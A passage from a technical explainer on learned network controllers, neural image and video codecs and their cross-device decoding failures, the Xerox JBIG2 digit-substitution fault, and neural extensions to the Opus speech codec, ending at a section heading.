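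BBR was also unfair when queues were long, and Mazilu and colleagues found the reason by looking at individual runs. Sometimes the second flow began just after the first had briefly slowed down to measure the path. The second flow then gained little bandwidth at the start, underestimated the path's capacity, and stopped speeding up too soon. For the neural controllers, the researchers could describe patterns and offer plausible explanations, but they warned against reading too much into them.

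It is uncertain whether any learned controller runs in production. Mazilu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was in its early days, and *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness as a question to settle before wide deployment. The controllers that both teams describe as widely deployed, such as Cubic, are hand-written. But a company could run a learned one without announcing it. Remy's rules required changes only to the sender, so a company could install something similar on its own servers without changing its customers' devices.

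### Proofs about single decisions

Some researchers have tried to prove properties of these networks instead of only testing them. whiRL, a tool from 2021, applies formal verification to learned controllers. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving Pensieve, a network that chooses the quality of streamed video. An engineer can ask whether Pensieve ever picks the highest quality when the viewer's device has almost no video buffered and the connection has been running at a particular low speed. The answer covers only situations close to the one specified, and someone has to think of each situation to check.

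Zangooei and colleagues built a tool, diffRL, that checks whole ranges of inputs. It makes two copies of the network, gives one of them a slightly altered input, and compares the outputs. If π(*x*) is the action that the network chooses for input *x*, and *s* is a small change, the tool might check that

|π(*x* + *s*) − π(*x*)| ≤ *d*

for every *x* in the range and every permitted *s*, so that a small error of measurement can never cause a large change in sending rate. It can also check direction, for example that a higher rate of packet loss never makes the controller send faster. Zangooei and colleagues applied it to Aurora, an early neural congestion controller, and other systems. Such properties follow from what any sensible controller should do.

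Canopy verifies controllers during training and favours those with provable properties. These proofs concern how a network responds to its inputs, so they don't rule out a controller that responds sensibly at every step but still recovers too slowly over several seconds.

### Searching for the worst case

In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) looked for failures of this longer kind. Their system, REGUARD, searches for scenarios with high regret, which is the best available alternative's score minus the learned controller's score in the same scenario. They used regret because a search for poor results alone tends to find broken networks on which no controller could do well.

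REGUARD compared Sage with BBR, Cubic and NewReno. It runs all four controllers in separate emulators and applies the same changes to each link. A search program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, chooses each change in bandwidth, delay or loss and earns a reward for widening the performance gap between Sage and the alternatives. The operator sets limits that keep the scenarios realistic.

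Any gap found this way is real, because a known controller did better under the same conditions, and the worst case is at least that bad. Hè and colleagues also prove that the search comes close to the true worst case if the search program is nearly optimal and the best alternative is nearly as good as possible. They do not prove that the search program is nearly optimal, so an operator learns much more from finding a large gap than from failing to find one.

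In tests of Sage, Pensieve and Park, a network that assigns jobs to servers, the average performance loss ranged from 43.5% for Park to 63.8% for Sage, although Sage had been within 2% of the best alternative on ordinary traffic. In one feasible scenario, with a fast link and occasional packet loss, Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR. Mazilu and colleagues had found learned controllers resistant to packet loss unrelated to congestion, so the results depend a good deal on which conditions a tester chooses.

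In another scenario, the link fell from 150 Mbps to 5 Mbps, and Sage cut its window from 261 packets to 11. The window took more than nine seconds to return to half its earlier size, while BBR's took a twentieth of a second. BBR's quick recovery helps only if the drop is short. At 5 Mbps, a window of a thousand packets takes more than two seconds to drain, and other traffic on the link would have to wait behind it. But Sage was slow even after the link recovered, taking 1.85 seconds to exceed 100 packets once the longest slow period ended.

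### Repairing Sage with readable rules

REGUARD leaves Sage's weights unchanged and uses rules to adjust some of its decisions. To find the rules, it compares Sage's decisions with those of whichever alternative did best, labels risky situations "back off" or "push harder", and searches for short combinations of measurements that identify those situations. One rule applies when packet loss is in the top 5% of its normal range, round trips are in the shortest quarter, and the delivery rate is in the lowest tenth. The short round trips indicate that no queue has formed, so Sage has slowed down too much, and the rule raises its sending rate by a fixed step. When no rule applies, Sage's decision stands.

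The first set of rules removed 80% of the gap. After three rounds of searching and repairing, the average gap the search could find fell from 63.8% to 3.8%, and performance on ordinary traffic improved slightly. Retraining Sage on the difficult scenarios worked much worse. In one comparison, it made the gap on ordinary traffic about 15 times larger, because changing shared weights affects behavior in every situation.

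These rules predict when Sage will go wrong, which is a useful part of what engineers would want from a mechanism. They do not explain why Sage's weights produce that behaviour, so they cannot rule out other kinds of failure. Hè and colleagues also left fairness between competing flows to future work. A rule that makes Sage send data more aggressively may take bandwidth from other flows, and their score would not reflect that.

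Chen and colleagues reached a more favourable view of learned controllers. They trained a separate adversary against each controller and let it vary the bandwidth within set limits. Link use fell by 7% for Canopy and 12% for Orca, compared with 17–30% for four hand-written controllers, including Cubic. Retraining Orca on the difficult cases also helped, and changed its performance on ordinary traffic by less than 1%. These results are compatible with REGUARD's because the two studies tested different controllers and measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured how far link use fell under each controller, while REGUARD searches for conditions in which a hand-written controller does well and the learned one does badly. An operator replacing BBR with Sage needs to know about those conditions, even if Sage is more robust on average.

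### Certifying actions instead of controllers

Hè and colleagues consider it impractical to verify a controller like Sage in its closed loop. A proof would need a mathematical model of the neural network and everything it interacts with, including packet timing in the Linux kernel, acknowledgement arrivals, queue growth and changes in link speed. It would have to track these through hundreds of round trips, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Testing Sage by simply distorting its 69 inputs doesn't solve the problem. The inputs depend on one another, so such a test can easily present Sage with a combination that no real network could produce, such as heavy losses from a full queue on a link with no congestion.

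Crowcroft, who had doubted in 2013 that anyone could easily defeat Remy, is a co-author of *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026). The paper's method puts a checker between the controller and the equipment that manages the queues, much like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It does not model the controller, which may be a neural network or anything else. The controller proposes an action many times a second, and the checker either passes the action on or replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies a set of limits.

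One limit keeps each queue below a maximum length:

data removed ≥ data waiting + most that can arrive − maximum queue

If a queue holds 60 kilobytes, its maximum is 80, and up to 50 more can arrive before the next decision, the equipment must forward or drop at least 30. Other limits reserve a share of the link for protected traffic. When no action can satisfy every limit, the checker reports this, switches to a fallback, and records by how much the fallback violates the limits.

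The guarantees hold only if arrivals stay within the declared maximum, the queue estimate is sound, and the equipment delivers at least the assumed service. Bilal and colleagues tested the method in a Python simulator and left tests on real network equipment for later. When a controller was designed to starve some queues, the checker greatly reduced the longest delays and restored the lost throughput, but it changed little with sensible controllers.

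This is consistent with what Hè and colleagues say about verification, because Bilal and colleagues prove that queues stay within limits but do not claim that the controller uses the network well. A limit on queue length would not have revealed Sage's failure, since a sender that transmits too little leaves the queue almost empty.

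## Image and video codecs that must decode the same file on every device

A learned codec is harder to introduce than a learned congestion controller because its encoder and decoder usually run on different devices. A company can install a congestion controller on its own servers without changing anyone else's device. But a photograph compressed on a phone may have to be decoded on a laptop, a television or another maker's phone, possibly years later. Nobody has to know why the codec's weights work for this to succeed, but some of the arithmetic has to agree exactly across devices, which is difficult to arrange for neural networks.

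### How a learned codec works

Engineers designed each step of the original JPEG format of 1992 by hand. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026), in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, explain that learned codecs keep the same overall plan but replace the hand-made steps with networks trained together. Most of them work like this:

1. An analysis network turns the picture into several grids of numbers, called latent values.
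2. The encoder rounds the latent values, which discards some detail.
3. The encoder also makes a much smaller summary of the latent values and sends it first. From this summary, a second, small network predicts how widely each latent value is likely to vary. This prediction is called the scale.
4. An entropy coder uses the scales to work out how probable each possible value is, and packs the latent values into bits. A value with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a value with a probability of one half costs one bit and a value with a probability of one in 16 costs four.
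5. The decoder reads the summary, runs the same small network to get the same scales, and unpacks the latent values. A synthesis network turns them back into a picture.

Training adjusts all the networks to reduce

*R* + λ*D*

where *R* is the expected number of bits, *D* is the difference between the restored picture and the original, and λ sets how much that difference matters. Rounding gives training no useful slope to follow, so developers often add random noise instead while they train the codec.

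Lu and colleagues compare a 2017 codec that used one fixed set of probabilities with a 2018 codec that used a small network to predict them from a summary. The 2017 codec needed about 68% more data than a common reference codec. The 2018 codec needed about 30% more, with nearly the same amount of computation as the 2017 codec. But the newer design only works if the sender and the receiver predict the same probabilities.

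### Why a tiny difference ruins the file

Arithmetic coding, a common form of entropy coding, represents a whole message as one number between 0 and 1. Suppose each symbol is either A or B, and the encoder gives A the interval from 0 to 0.60 and B the rest. To encode A, the encoder keeps A's interval. To encode B next, it divides that interval in the same proportions and keeps the upper part, from 0.36 to 0.60. The encoder can then send any number in that range, such as 0.595, to represent the message AB.

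Now suppose the decoder computes a slightly different probability and gives A the interval from 0 to 0.59. The number 0.595 falls just outside it, so the decoder reads B. It then divides B's interval, from 0.59 to 1, and finds 0.595 in A's part, near the bottom. The decoder has read BA instead of AB, and it will look for every later symbol in the wrong place. Many codecs also use decoded values to predict the next ones, which adds further errors.

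Practical codecs prepare the probabilities in advance. JPEG AI, the learned image standard, has 32 sets of probabilities for its main latent values and uses the scale to pick one for each value. Most small differences between devices have no effect, because both devices still pick the same set. But if one device computes 7.4999 and the other 7.5001, they may round to different sets.

This rarely happens to any single value, but a picture contains many values. JPEG AI uses 256 grids of latent values, each one-sixteenth of the picture's width and height, or one value per pixel in total. If two devices disagreed on one value in ten million, and the disagreements were independent, about 70% of 12-megapixel photographs would fail to decode.

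Devices can get different results because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. The 16-bit format that many neural chips use can store only even numbers just above 2,048. If you add 1 to 2,048, the result rounds back to 2,048, and the same happens when you add another 1, but if you add the two 1s together first, the total is 2,050. A network adds up thousands of products, and each chip's software adds them in the order that runs fastest on that chip.

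### Published failures

DCVC-RT is a neural video codec that compresses better than the best hand-written ones. In *MLVC*, Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues (2026) used it to encode a video on an Apple M3 chip's neural accelerator and decode it on an Intel one. The decoded video was completely corrupted, even with an integer version of the codec. DCVC-RT's designers had checked compatibility only between Nvidia graphics chips.

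The Microsoft team also counted how many frames of a 96-frame video decoded correctly on different devices. They repeated the test with calibration data, an extra stream that another team proposed to help the decoder when a scale is near a boundary.

| Encoded on | Decoded on | Correct frames | With calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm main processor, 32-bit | The same processor | 96 | 96 |
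| | Apple M3 Pro main processor | 65 | 96 |
| | Intel Xeon main processor | 71 | 96 |
| Apple M3 Pro neural accelerator, 16-bit | The same accelerator | 96 | 96 |
| | Apple M3 Pro graphics processor | 0 | 0 |
| | Apple M3 Pro main processor | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the encoder and decoder ran on different parts of the same model of chip. Calibration worked for the 32-bit calculations, where the encoder's and decoder's scales differed by less than a ten-thousandth of the step from one set of probabilities to the next. In the 16-bit calculations they differed by about half a step, which is too much for calibration to correct. A maker who tested the codec on only one device would have seen no fault, because every frame decoded correctly on the hardware that encoded it.

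Gao and Zhang (2026), in *LEAN-3D*, found a similar failure in RENO, a learned codec for point clouds, the sets of 3D points that laser scanners produce. When a small Nvidia Jetson board encoded the data and a desktop computer decoded it, decoding failed every time. This result comes from one pair of machines, but such a codec is meant for uses like sending a robot's scans of its surroundings to a desktop computer.

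The repair gives up some accuracy in the probabilities. The network scores 16 possible symbols, and the codec rounds the scores to integers and uses them to rank the symbols. The top symbol always gets 60,000 of 65,536 shares and each of the others gets 369 or 370, no matter how far apart the scores were. Coding the top symbol therefore takes about 0.13 bits, and coding any other takes about 7.5. In the new codec, which also uses a smaller network, the part of the file coded this way grew from 0.041 to 0.047 megabytes per frame. All the tested sequences decoded correctly, but the guarantee covers only the steps after rounding. Two devices could still round a score differently and rank two nearly equal symbols in a different order.

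In *Streamable Neural Video Compression*, Arunruangsirilert, Sun and Katto (2026) tested DCVC-RT on 12 Nvidia graphics chips from four generations. With the usual 16-bit arithmetic, only very similar chips could decode one another's video. Nvidia's software chooses its method of calculation partly by the number of processing units on a chip, so even two chips from the same generation can produce results that differ in the last digits.

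Arunruangsirilert and colleagues switched to 32-bit floating-point arithmetic for the few calculations that later frames depend on most. This removed most mismatches within a chip generation and made recent generations compatible with one another at 1080p, although some combinations of chip and resolution still failed. They avoided integer arithmetic because, by their account, 8-bit versions of some codecs need up to 80% more data, and a 16-bit version of DCVC-RT runs up to five times slower.

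The team also found a fault unrelated to rounding. The original DCVC-RT program ran the encoder and decoder together, with shared memory. Once they put the two on separate machines, the decoder kept a copy of the last picture that the encoder did not have. When the codec first refreshed its memory, the decoder took a different path through the code from the encoder, and decoding failed.

### Three ways to make the scales agree

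JPEG AI, Apple's image codec PICO and Microsoft's video codec MLVC all reduce the arithmetic that has to match across devices. Each codec predicts every latent value and encodes only the remainder, which is the actual value minus the prediction. The entropy coder models the remainders as clustered around zero, so it needs only their scale to compute their probabilities. If two devices make slightly different predictions, the decoder still unpacks the right remainders and the restored picture changes only a little, but if the scales differ, the rest of the file may be unreadable.

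**JPEG AI** computes the scales with integers. Integer sums are the same in any order, provided no total gets too large for its register. *An Overview of the JPEG AI Learning-Based Image Coding Standard* (Esenlik, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the whole entropy-decoding stage needs only 8-bit multipliers and 32-bit registers, and cites a proof that the registers cannot overflow.

A simple case shows why such a proof is possible. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most 16,384, so a signed 32-bit register can hold the sum of more than 130,000 of them. A layer that adds a few thousand products therefore cannot overflow the register, whatever the image. A complete proof must also cover the codec's rescaling of numbers between layers.

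This approach needs a network small enough to run on a general-purpose processor, because entropy decoding is largely sequential and runs poorly on neural accelerators. JPEG AI therefore uses a very light network for the scales and a separate network for the predictions, and the prediction network can run on an accelerator in ordinary arithmetic. Esenlik and colleagues measured the effect of switching off the codec's optional tools, but those tests do not show how much larger the integer network makes the files.

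**PICO** also uses a separate small network for the scales. In *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression*, Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2026) converted this network's weights and intermediate values to 8-bit integers but found that this did not guarantee identical results on every device. Most tools for running 8-bit networks still rescale the results with fractional numbers, which chips may round differently. The Apple team therefore runs the network on the phone's main processor, which follows the IEEE standard for rounding.

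Measurements by Pärnamaa and colleagues support this decision. The team ran a single 8-bit layer, with identical weights and inputs, on chips from Apple, Intel and Qualcomm. No two graphics processors or neural accelerators gave the same output. The accelerators multiplied and rounded in different ways, and Apple's older ones only simulated 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit fractions. On main processors, one software library gave identical results on all three companies' chips, but Apple's and Intel's own libraries gave slightly different results. Using the main processor is therefore safe only if the software performs the same operations everywhere. JPEG AI avoids this problem because its standard specifies the integer calculation itself.

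PICO's method takes processor time, but Apple's team keeps most of it from adding to the total time by dividing the picture into tiles of 504 by 504 pixels, so the main processor can unpack one tile while the accelerator works on another. Neighbouring tiles could come out in slightly different colours, so the team had to add a penalty for this to the training objective. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, PICO encodes a 12-megapixel photograph in as little as 230 milliseconds and decodes it in 150.

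In Apple's study with human raters, competing codecs, including JPEG AI and four hand-written ones (AV1, AV2, VVC and ECM), needed 2.3 to 3 times as much data as PICO for equal quality. PICO needed 20–40% less data than the best learned alternatives. These gains come mostly from how Apple designed and trained the codec, not from its method of matching the scales. Apple trained it to produce pictures that look good to people, which risks invented detail. The team chose the decoder's structure by automated search, starting with 1.4 million candidates, timing 10,000 on a phone, partly training 1,000 and fully training 20.

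**MLVC** sends the scales in the file, so the decoder does not need a network to predict them. Sending every scale would take about as much data as the frame itself, so MLVC normally shares one among 128 latent values, covering an eight-by-eight block in two grids. Sharing works because neighbouring parts of a picture tend to need similar scales. The encoder compresses the shared scales using fixed probabilities that every device stores. The decoder decompresses them, copies each one across its block and looks up the result in a table. None of these steps depends on how a chip rounds.

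Pärnamaa and colleagues built MLVC from DCVC-RT and measured each change against the H.265 encoder built into Intel chips. With encoding and decoding on the same kind of device, DCVC-RT needed 68.6% less data than H.265 for equal pixel accuracy. When it also sent its scales, it needed 54.5% less, so its files grew by roughly 45%. Removing adaptive probabilities altogether would have required 20.5% more data than H.265. Sending the scales also made decoding faster, from 75 to 97 frames per second on an Apple M3 Pro, because the decoder no longer had to alternate between unpacking values and running a network.

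Matching scales did not fully solve the problem for video. A video codec builds each frame partly from stored data from earlier ones, so small differences in the pictures accumulate. In one extreme case, features of a teddy bear gradually spread into a person's face. When clips of people talking were encoded on an Apple accelerator and decoded on a graphics processor, the first version of MLVC needed about twice as much data as H.265 for the same accuracy.

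The team dealt with this drift by using only simple functions, such as the ReLU, that Apple's accelerator computes without error. They also made the codec regularly return to an older frame or restart from a complete one, and added a better memory. The final version saved 58.7% across devices on those clips, close to the 60.2% it saved on one device.

Viewers' ratings give a fairer idea of how much extra data compatibility requires, because the team also trained a version of DCVC-RT for visual quality. At low resolution, that version needed 81.9% less data than H.265, and MLVC needed 75.5% less. Pärnamaa and colleagues call this gap of about six percentage points modest, but it means that MLVC sends roughly 35% more data than DCVC-RT. However, callers can use DCVC-RT only if their devices can decode it.

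On one standard set of clips, MLVC needed 45.2% less data than Intel's hardware H.265 encoder for equal pixel accuracy, but the slow H.265 reference software needed 41.7% less than the hardware encoder. Most of MLVC's saving on these clips therefore comes from comparing it with a fast encoder instead of a thorough one. The hardware encoder is still the right comparison for video calls, where the reference software would be impractical. MLVC runs at about 100 frames per second at 360p on Apple, Intel and Qualcomm accelerators, but at only 27 at 720p.

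| Codec | How devices get the same scales | Main cost | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG AI | A small network whose integer arithmetic the standard fixes | The network must be light enough for a main processor | 16–27% less data than VVC, averaged over seven automatic measures |
| PICO | An 8-bit network that runs on the main processor | Processor time, and tiles that need special training | Rivals need 2.3–3 times as much data in human ratings |
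| MLVC | Scales sent in the file | About 45% more data before other improvements | 75.5% less data than hardware H.265 in human ratings |

The savings in the last column are not comparable, since each team used a different reference and a different way of judging quality.

### Trained weights in an international standard

The Joint Photographic Experts Group (JPEG) began the JPEG AI project in 2019. It called for proposals in January 2022, received seven, and combined those from Bytedance and Huawei. ISO, the international standards body, published the core of the standard in September 2025. Esenlik and colleagues call it the first international standard to use learned image compression.

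The weights are normative, meaning a decoder must use them to comply with the standard. The standard supplies four sets for different levels of quality, and anyone can download them, so the complete decoder is available to every company. The highest-quality set uses roughly 20 times as many bits per pixel as the lowest. For devices that hold only one set, the committee's experiments found that Model 2 was the most robust and efficient choice, according to SIGMM Records' *JPEG Column* (2025).

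*Information technology — JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* (2025), ISO's catalogue entry for the core standard, puts encoding outside the standard's scope. A company may therefore train its own analysis network, or improve it later, as long as the resulting file conforms to the standard. Older image and video standards also leave encoder design open. But a new encoder still has to produce latent values that the fixed synthesis networks turn into a good picture.

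The standard includes three synthesis networks, any of which can restore a picture from the same file. The simplest needs about 14,000 multiplications per pixel and suits cheaper phones and laptops without accelerators. The middle one needs 28,000. The largest, for computers with powerful graphics chips, needs 215,000 and tends to give more vivid colours, closer to the original. In early trials, one phone decoded an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in under 20 milliseconds, and in another test, decoding a 4K image took about 190 milliseconds.

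Two devices may therefore show different pictures from the same file and both comply with the standard. Even devices with the same synthesis network need not match exactly, because the standard requires identical bits only up to the end of entropy decoding. After that, chips may round differently, and decoders may skip the final filters that sharpen edges and correct colours. The committee left exact pictures and lossless compression out of the first version so that manufacturers could use their existing hardware. This is a sensible compromise for a single photograph, since differences don't accumulate from frame to frame as they do in MLVC, but it would be a poor choice for an archive that needs every copy to be identical.

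### What JPEG AI gains, and where it doesn't

Esenlik and colleagues compared JPEG AI with the still-image mode of VVC, a strong hand-written video standard from 2020. For each of seven automatic quality measures, they calculated how much more or less data JPEG AI needed to reach the same score as VVC. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two pictures at several levels of detail. VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and PSNR-HVS measures errors weighted by how noticeable they are to the eye. Negative numbers in the table mean that JPEG AI needed less data.

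| Test images | Decoder | Average of all seven | MS-SSIM | VIF | PSNR-HVS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG AI's own set | Simplest | −16.2% | −30.9% | +6.9% | +2.9% |
| | Middle | −20.2% | −33.0% | +1.4% | −1.9% |
| | Largest | −22.1% | −34.8% | −2.0% | −2.5% |
| Kodak | Simplest | −7.5% | −29.8% | +18.1% | +25.3% |
| | Middle | −12.9% | −32.1% | +11.4% | +14.5% |
| | Largest | −21.1% | −37.3% | 0.0% | +4.4% |
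| CLIC 2024 | Simplest | −12.1% | −25.7% | +22.6% | +7.3% |
| | Middle | −16.8% | −28.4% | +15.4% | +1.9% |
| | Largest | −24.9% | −34.5% | +2.8% | −6.3% |

Pairing a second encoder with the largest decoder raised the average saving on JPEG AI's own images to 27%. That pair also saved 8.5% as measured by VIF and 8.8% by PSNR-HVS.

JPEG AI's average gain combines very different results on different measures. It scores very well on MS-SSIM, which was part of its training objective, but gains little or loses on VIF and PSNR-HVS. The committee also added a tool that adjusts the scales and remainders, mainly to raise the scores on three other measures. When Esenlik and colleagues switched it off, the saving on VMAF, one of the three, fell from 34.9% to 28.8%. Some of the average gain therefore comes from tuning for the measures, although a better score on a good measure may also mean a better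 picture.

In Esenlik and colleagues' results, the simplest decoder's average saving drops by more than half on the Kodak photographs, where it needs 25.3% more data than VVC when quality is measured by PSNR-HVS. These figures are hard to reconcile with their description of the variation between sets of images as negligible. A phone maker choosing that decoder should expect a smaller benefit than the headline average suggests.

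Tests of JPEG AI with human viewers have given mixed results. SIGMM Records reports that it often beat VVC, AVIF and JPEG XL in the committee's evaluations, and performed about as well as ECM, an experimental successor to VVC, in informal viewing. In Apple's study, JPEG AI fell within the same range as the hand-written codecs, well behind PICO. Apple was testing its own product, but it had people rate the pictures, which is closer to a photo codec's purpose than any automatic score.

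JPEG AI is weakest on artificial images. It struggles with sharp straight lines and reproduces letters in screenshots less well than VVC. Esenlik and colleagues attribute this to limited time and to the lack of tools or weights made for such images. During development, the committee also found a rarer fault. To save time, the decoder skips latent values whose predicted scale is very small, which can be up to 80% of all latent values. This occasionally left visible flaws, so the committee added a simple switch that lets the encoder cancel the skipping in any small block of values, though the encoder must first detect the flaw.

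### The conformance tests

Part 4 of the standard contains a set of conformance tests for each combination of decoder type and capacity. A decoder complies with the standard if it passes all the tests for its combination. JPEG (2025) announced in November 2025 that Part 4 had passed its ballot and was going to publication. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) catalogue entry, *Information technology* (2026), lists the same text as approved on 13 June 2026 and in force, in a pre-publication version. An undated JPEG work plan puts the ISO edition at stage 60.00, one step short of publication, but it omits ITU's approval and may be out of date.

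These tests check only whether a device carries out the specified calculation, exactly for entropy decoding and within a tolerance for the picture. A device that passes can still produce a poor picture from an unusual photograph, because the weights may handle it badly. The tests also cover a finite number of files, so they could miss a programming error that affects only rare values. The overflow proof rules out one such error for every file, provided the device follows the specification.

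### Products

It is uncertain whether any company had shipped a learned image or video codec by late 2026. The best evidence on video calls comes from Pärnamaa and colleagues at Microsoft, which makes Teams. They wrote in 2026 that production systems such as Zoom, Teams and WebRTC, the technology for calls in web browsers, still did not use neural codecs. Microsoft has released MLVC's code, but that does not mean Teams uses it.

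Apple's timings show that PICO is fast enough for an iPhone, but not that iPhones use it. The phone decoders for JPEG AI were preliminary versions built to expose problems. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues still described the field as moving from academic prototypes towards industrial validation. A company that controls both ends of a service, such as a messaging app, could adopt a learned codec without telling anyone. A phone maker that wanted to save its customers' photographs with a learned codec would first need other companies to build the decoder into their devices.

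## Speech and image codecs that can alter content

A codec may restore a sharp, natural-looking page with a digit that was never on it, or clear speech with the wrong consonant. Comparing devices' outputs cannot reveal such an error, because two devices can decode a file to exactly the same bits and both give the wrong content. The best-documented case involves a hand-coded compression method in office scanners.

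### The Xerox scanner fault

David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* describes how a Xerox WorkCentre changed the room sizes on a construction plan in July 2013. In the copy, one room measured about 22 square metres, while the much larger room next to it was labelled 14. In a cost table, a 65 became an 85, which somebody noticed only because such tables usually list costs in ascending order.

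The Xerox scanners saved pages in JBIG2, a format for scanned text. To save space, the encoder cuts a page into small patches, groups those that look alike, and stores one patch from each group to use in place of the others. If it groups a small 6 with the 8s, the saved page can show a sharp 8 instead. JBIG2 also allows a lossless version, which stores the difference between each patch and its substitute, but Xerox seems to have left that step out. One scanner model made the same mistakes every time, while another produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs.

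Xerox had warned that characters could change under the compression setting called "normal", in one notice in the machine's settings and two more in a 300-page manual. Yet the support staff Kriesel contacted had never heard of the problem and were amazed when they reproduced it. Xerox then told customers that the factory settings were safe. HuffPost UK added a correction to *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* with the company's claim that users would see the fault only if they changed two settings. On 9 August, Kriesel reproduced the fault with the compression setting that Xerox recommended. Three days later, Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could alter numbers under every compression setting.

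Xerox's patch removed the pattern matching altogether. Hundreds of thousands of machines needed the patch, but Xerox had no central list of customers, so it is unclear how many received it. In March 2015, Germany's federal office for information security banned JBIG2 for archiving.

People understood the mechanism here, but the fault still lasted eight years because its results looked right. Readers have no reason to check a sharp digit against the original, as they would a blurred one. People found these errors where something else on the page contradicted them, but a list of medicines might contain nothing that contradicts a wrong dose.

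### Neural networks in the Opus codec

Opus is a free codec for speech and music that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardized in 2012. With version 1.5 in 2024, its developers began using deep learning to process or generate the sound itself. They added neural networks to the existing codec for three jobs.

**Packet-loss concealment** fills the gap when a packet does not arrive. A packet normally holds 20 milliseconds of sound, which is shorter than most speech sounds, so the decoder can usually extrapolate from what came just before. Opus previously did this only with hand-tuned rules, but it can now use a neural network instead, which runs only in the decoder and only when sound is missing.

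Networks often lose packets in bursts, and a long burst can remove a whole word. The Opus developers noted that a generative model could easily fill the gap with plausible words. They rejected this because "we believe it is good to have the listener hear the same words".

**Deep redundancy**, or DRED, sends the missing words again instead of guessing them. Each packet carries, besides its own 20 milliseconds, a very compact description of up to a second or more of earlier speech. Valin and Buethe (2026), in *Deep Audio Redundancy (DRED) Extension for the Opus Codec*, set out the steps:

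1. Every 10 milliseconds, the encoder measures 20 features of the voice. Eighteen describe how its energy is spread over low and high frequencies, and the other two describe its pitch and how strongly the vocal cords are sounding.
2. A network compresses each 40 milliseconds of these features into 25 numbers. The encoder rounds them, usually more coarsely for older speech, and packs them into bits.
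3. If packets are lost, the receiver takes the next one that arrives and runs a second network to recover the features. It starts with the most recent speech and works backwards.
4. A vocoder, which is a program that produces speech from such features, makes the missing sound and joins it to the last sound the listener heard.

DRED uses around 500 bits to encode a second of speech. Repeating a second of speech in each of the 50 packets sent per second takes about 25 kilobits per second (kb/s), within the developers' range of 12 to 32 kb/s. DRED takes the probabilities it uses to compress the encoded speech from fixed tables, not a network, so it avoids the mismatched predictions that ruin files in some learned image and video codecs.

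The features leave out the exact shape of the sound wave. The listener therefore hears new speech generated from the features, and any error in them may produce a wrong sound that is clearly spoken. DRED limits these errors by acting only on lost packets. Older decoders and those with an incompatible version of the network ignore the extra data.

Speech enhancement reduces the harshness of speech compressed to a low bitrate. In the simpler version, LACE, the sound passes only through a conventional filter, which the network adjusts from moment to moment. This greatly limits the network's ability to produce a consonant the speaker didn't say. NoLACE adds more powerful non-linear processing, which loosens that limit somewhat.

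Opus 1.6, released in December 2025, can add frequencies from 8 to 20 kilohertz that the sender never transmitted. The Opus developers argue that this is safe for speech because everything that distinguishes one speech sound from another is already present below 8 kilohertz. They do not attempt the same for traditional telephone audio, which has a much narrower range, because the results tend to be unreliable. Much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" lies above the telephone range, so a neural network would have to guess which one the speaker said.

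In Opus 1.5, all the neural features were off by default. App developers had to include them and then switch them on, so the number of apps with a recent version of Opus does not show how many calls use the features.

### Sounding good and being understood

Lechler and Wojcicki (2026), in *Test Battery for Opus ML Codec Extensions*, tested several versions of Opus in three ways. For clean speech, listeners compared the codec's output with the original and scored its quality from 0 to 100. For recordings with mild noise or echo, they rated how much the codec had degraded the sound, with 5 as the best score. The third test was a rhyme test, in which a listener hears one word of a pair such as "veal" and "feel" and chooses which it was. The words in each pair differ in a single speech sound, so context doesn't help.

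| Version | Data rate (bits per second) | Quality, clean speech | Rhyme test, clean speech | Rating, noise and echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | – | 98.3 | 94.9 ± 1.3 | 4.7 |
| Opus | 9,000 | 56.2 | 89.0 ± 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Opus with LACE | 9,000 | 70.2 | 90.6 ± 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Opus with NoLACE | 9,000 | 85.4 | 90.0 ± 2.0 | 4.3 |
| Opus | 6,000 | 24.0 | 86.3 ± 2.4 | 3.0 |
| DRED, version 1.5 | 1,772 | 60.6 | 90.5 ± 2.2 | 3.1 |
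| DRED, version 1.5 | 423 | 41.1 | 80.9 ± 3.3 | 1.8 |
| DRED, retrained candidate A | 425 | 37.5 | 82.9 ± 2.9 | 1.9 |
| DRED, retrained candidate B | 456 | 36.8 | 84.8 ± 2.7 | 1.9 |

NoLACE raised the quality of Opus at 9 kb/s by 29 points, but the rhyme score rose by only one, well within the margin of error. The two measures can also rank codecs in opposite orders. Plain Opus at 6 kb/s sounded much worse than DRED at its lowest rate, 24 points against 41, yet listeners identified more of its words. Chance would not easily explain that 5.4-point gap, if the two results are independent. Someone choosing between them only on the quality of clean speech would pick DRED, even though listeners misunderstood it more often.

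At very low bitrates, the DRED network in Opus 1.5 smoothed over quick changes in the sound, which could make speech seem slurred. For version 1.6, the developers changed the training objective to use the fourth power of each error, which discourages rare large errors far more strongly than squaring does. An error of size 10 counts as much as 10,000 errors of size 1, compared with 100 under squaring. The developers report that speech from the new version is easier to understand but does not sound better.

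The table only partly supports them. Both retrained candidates did better than version 1.5 on the rhyme test at the lowest rate, but scored lower for quality. The larger improvement, 3.9 points, is slightly smaller than the combined margin of error, and candidate B also used 8% more data. The developers also published a chart of which speech sounds listeners confused with which. The chart is more informative than the total because a codec that usually turns "f" into "v" needs a different repair from one that makes every consonant slightly unclear.

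### Why the usual tests miss changed words

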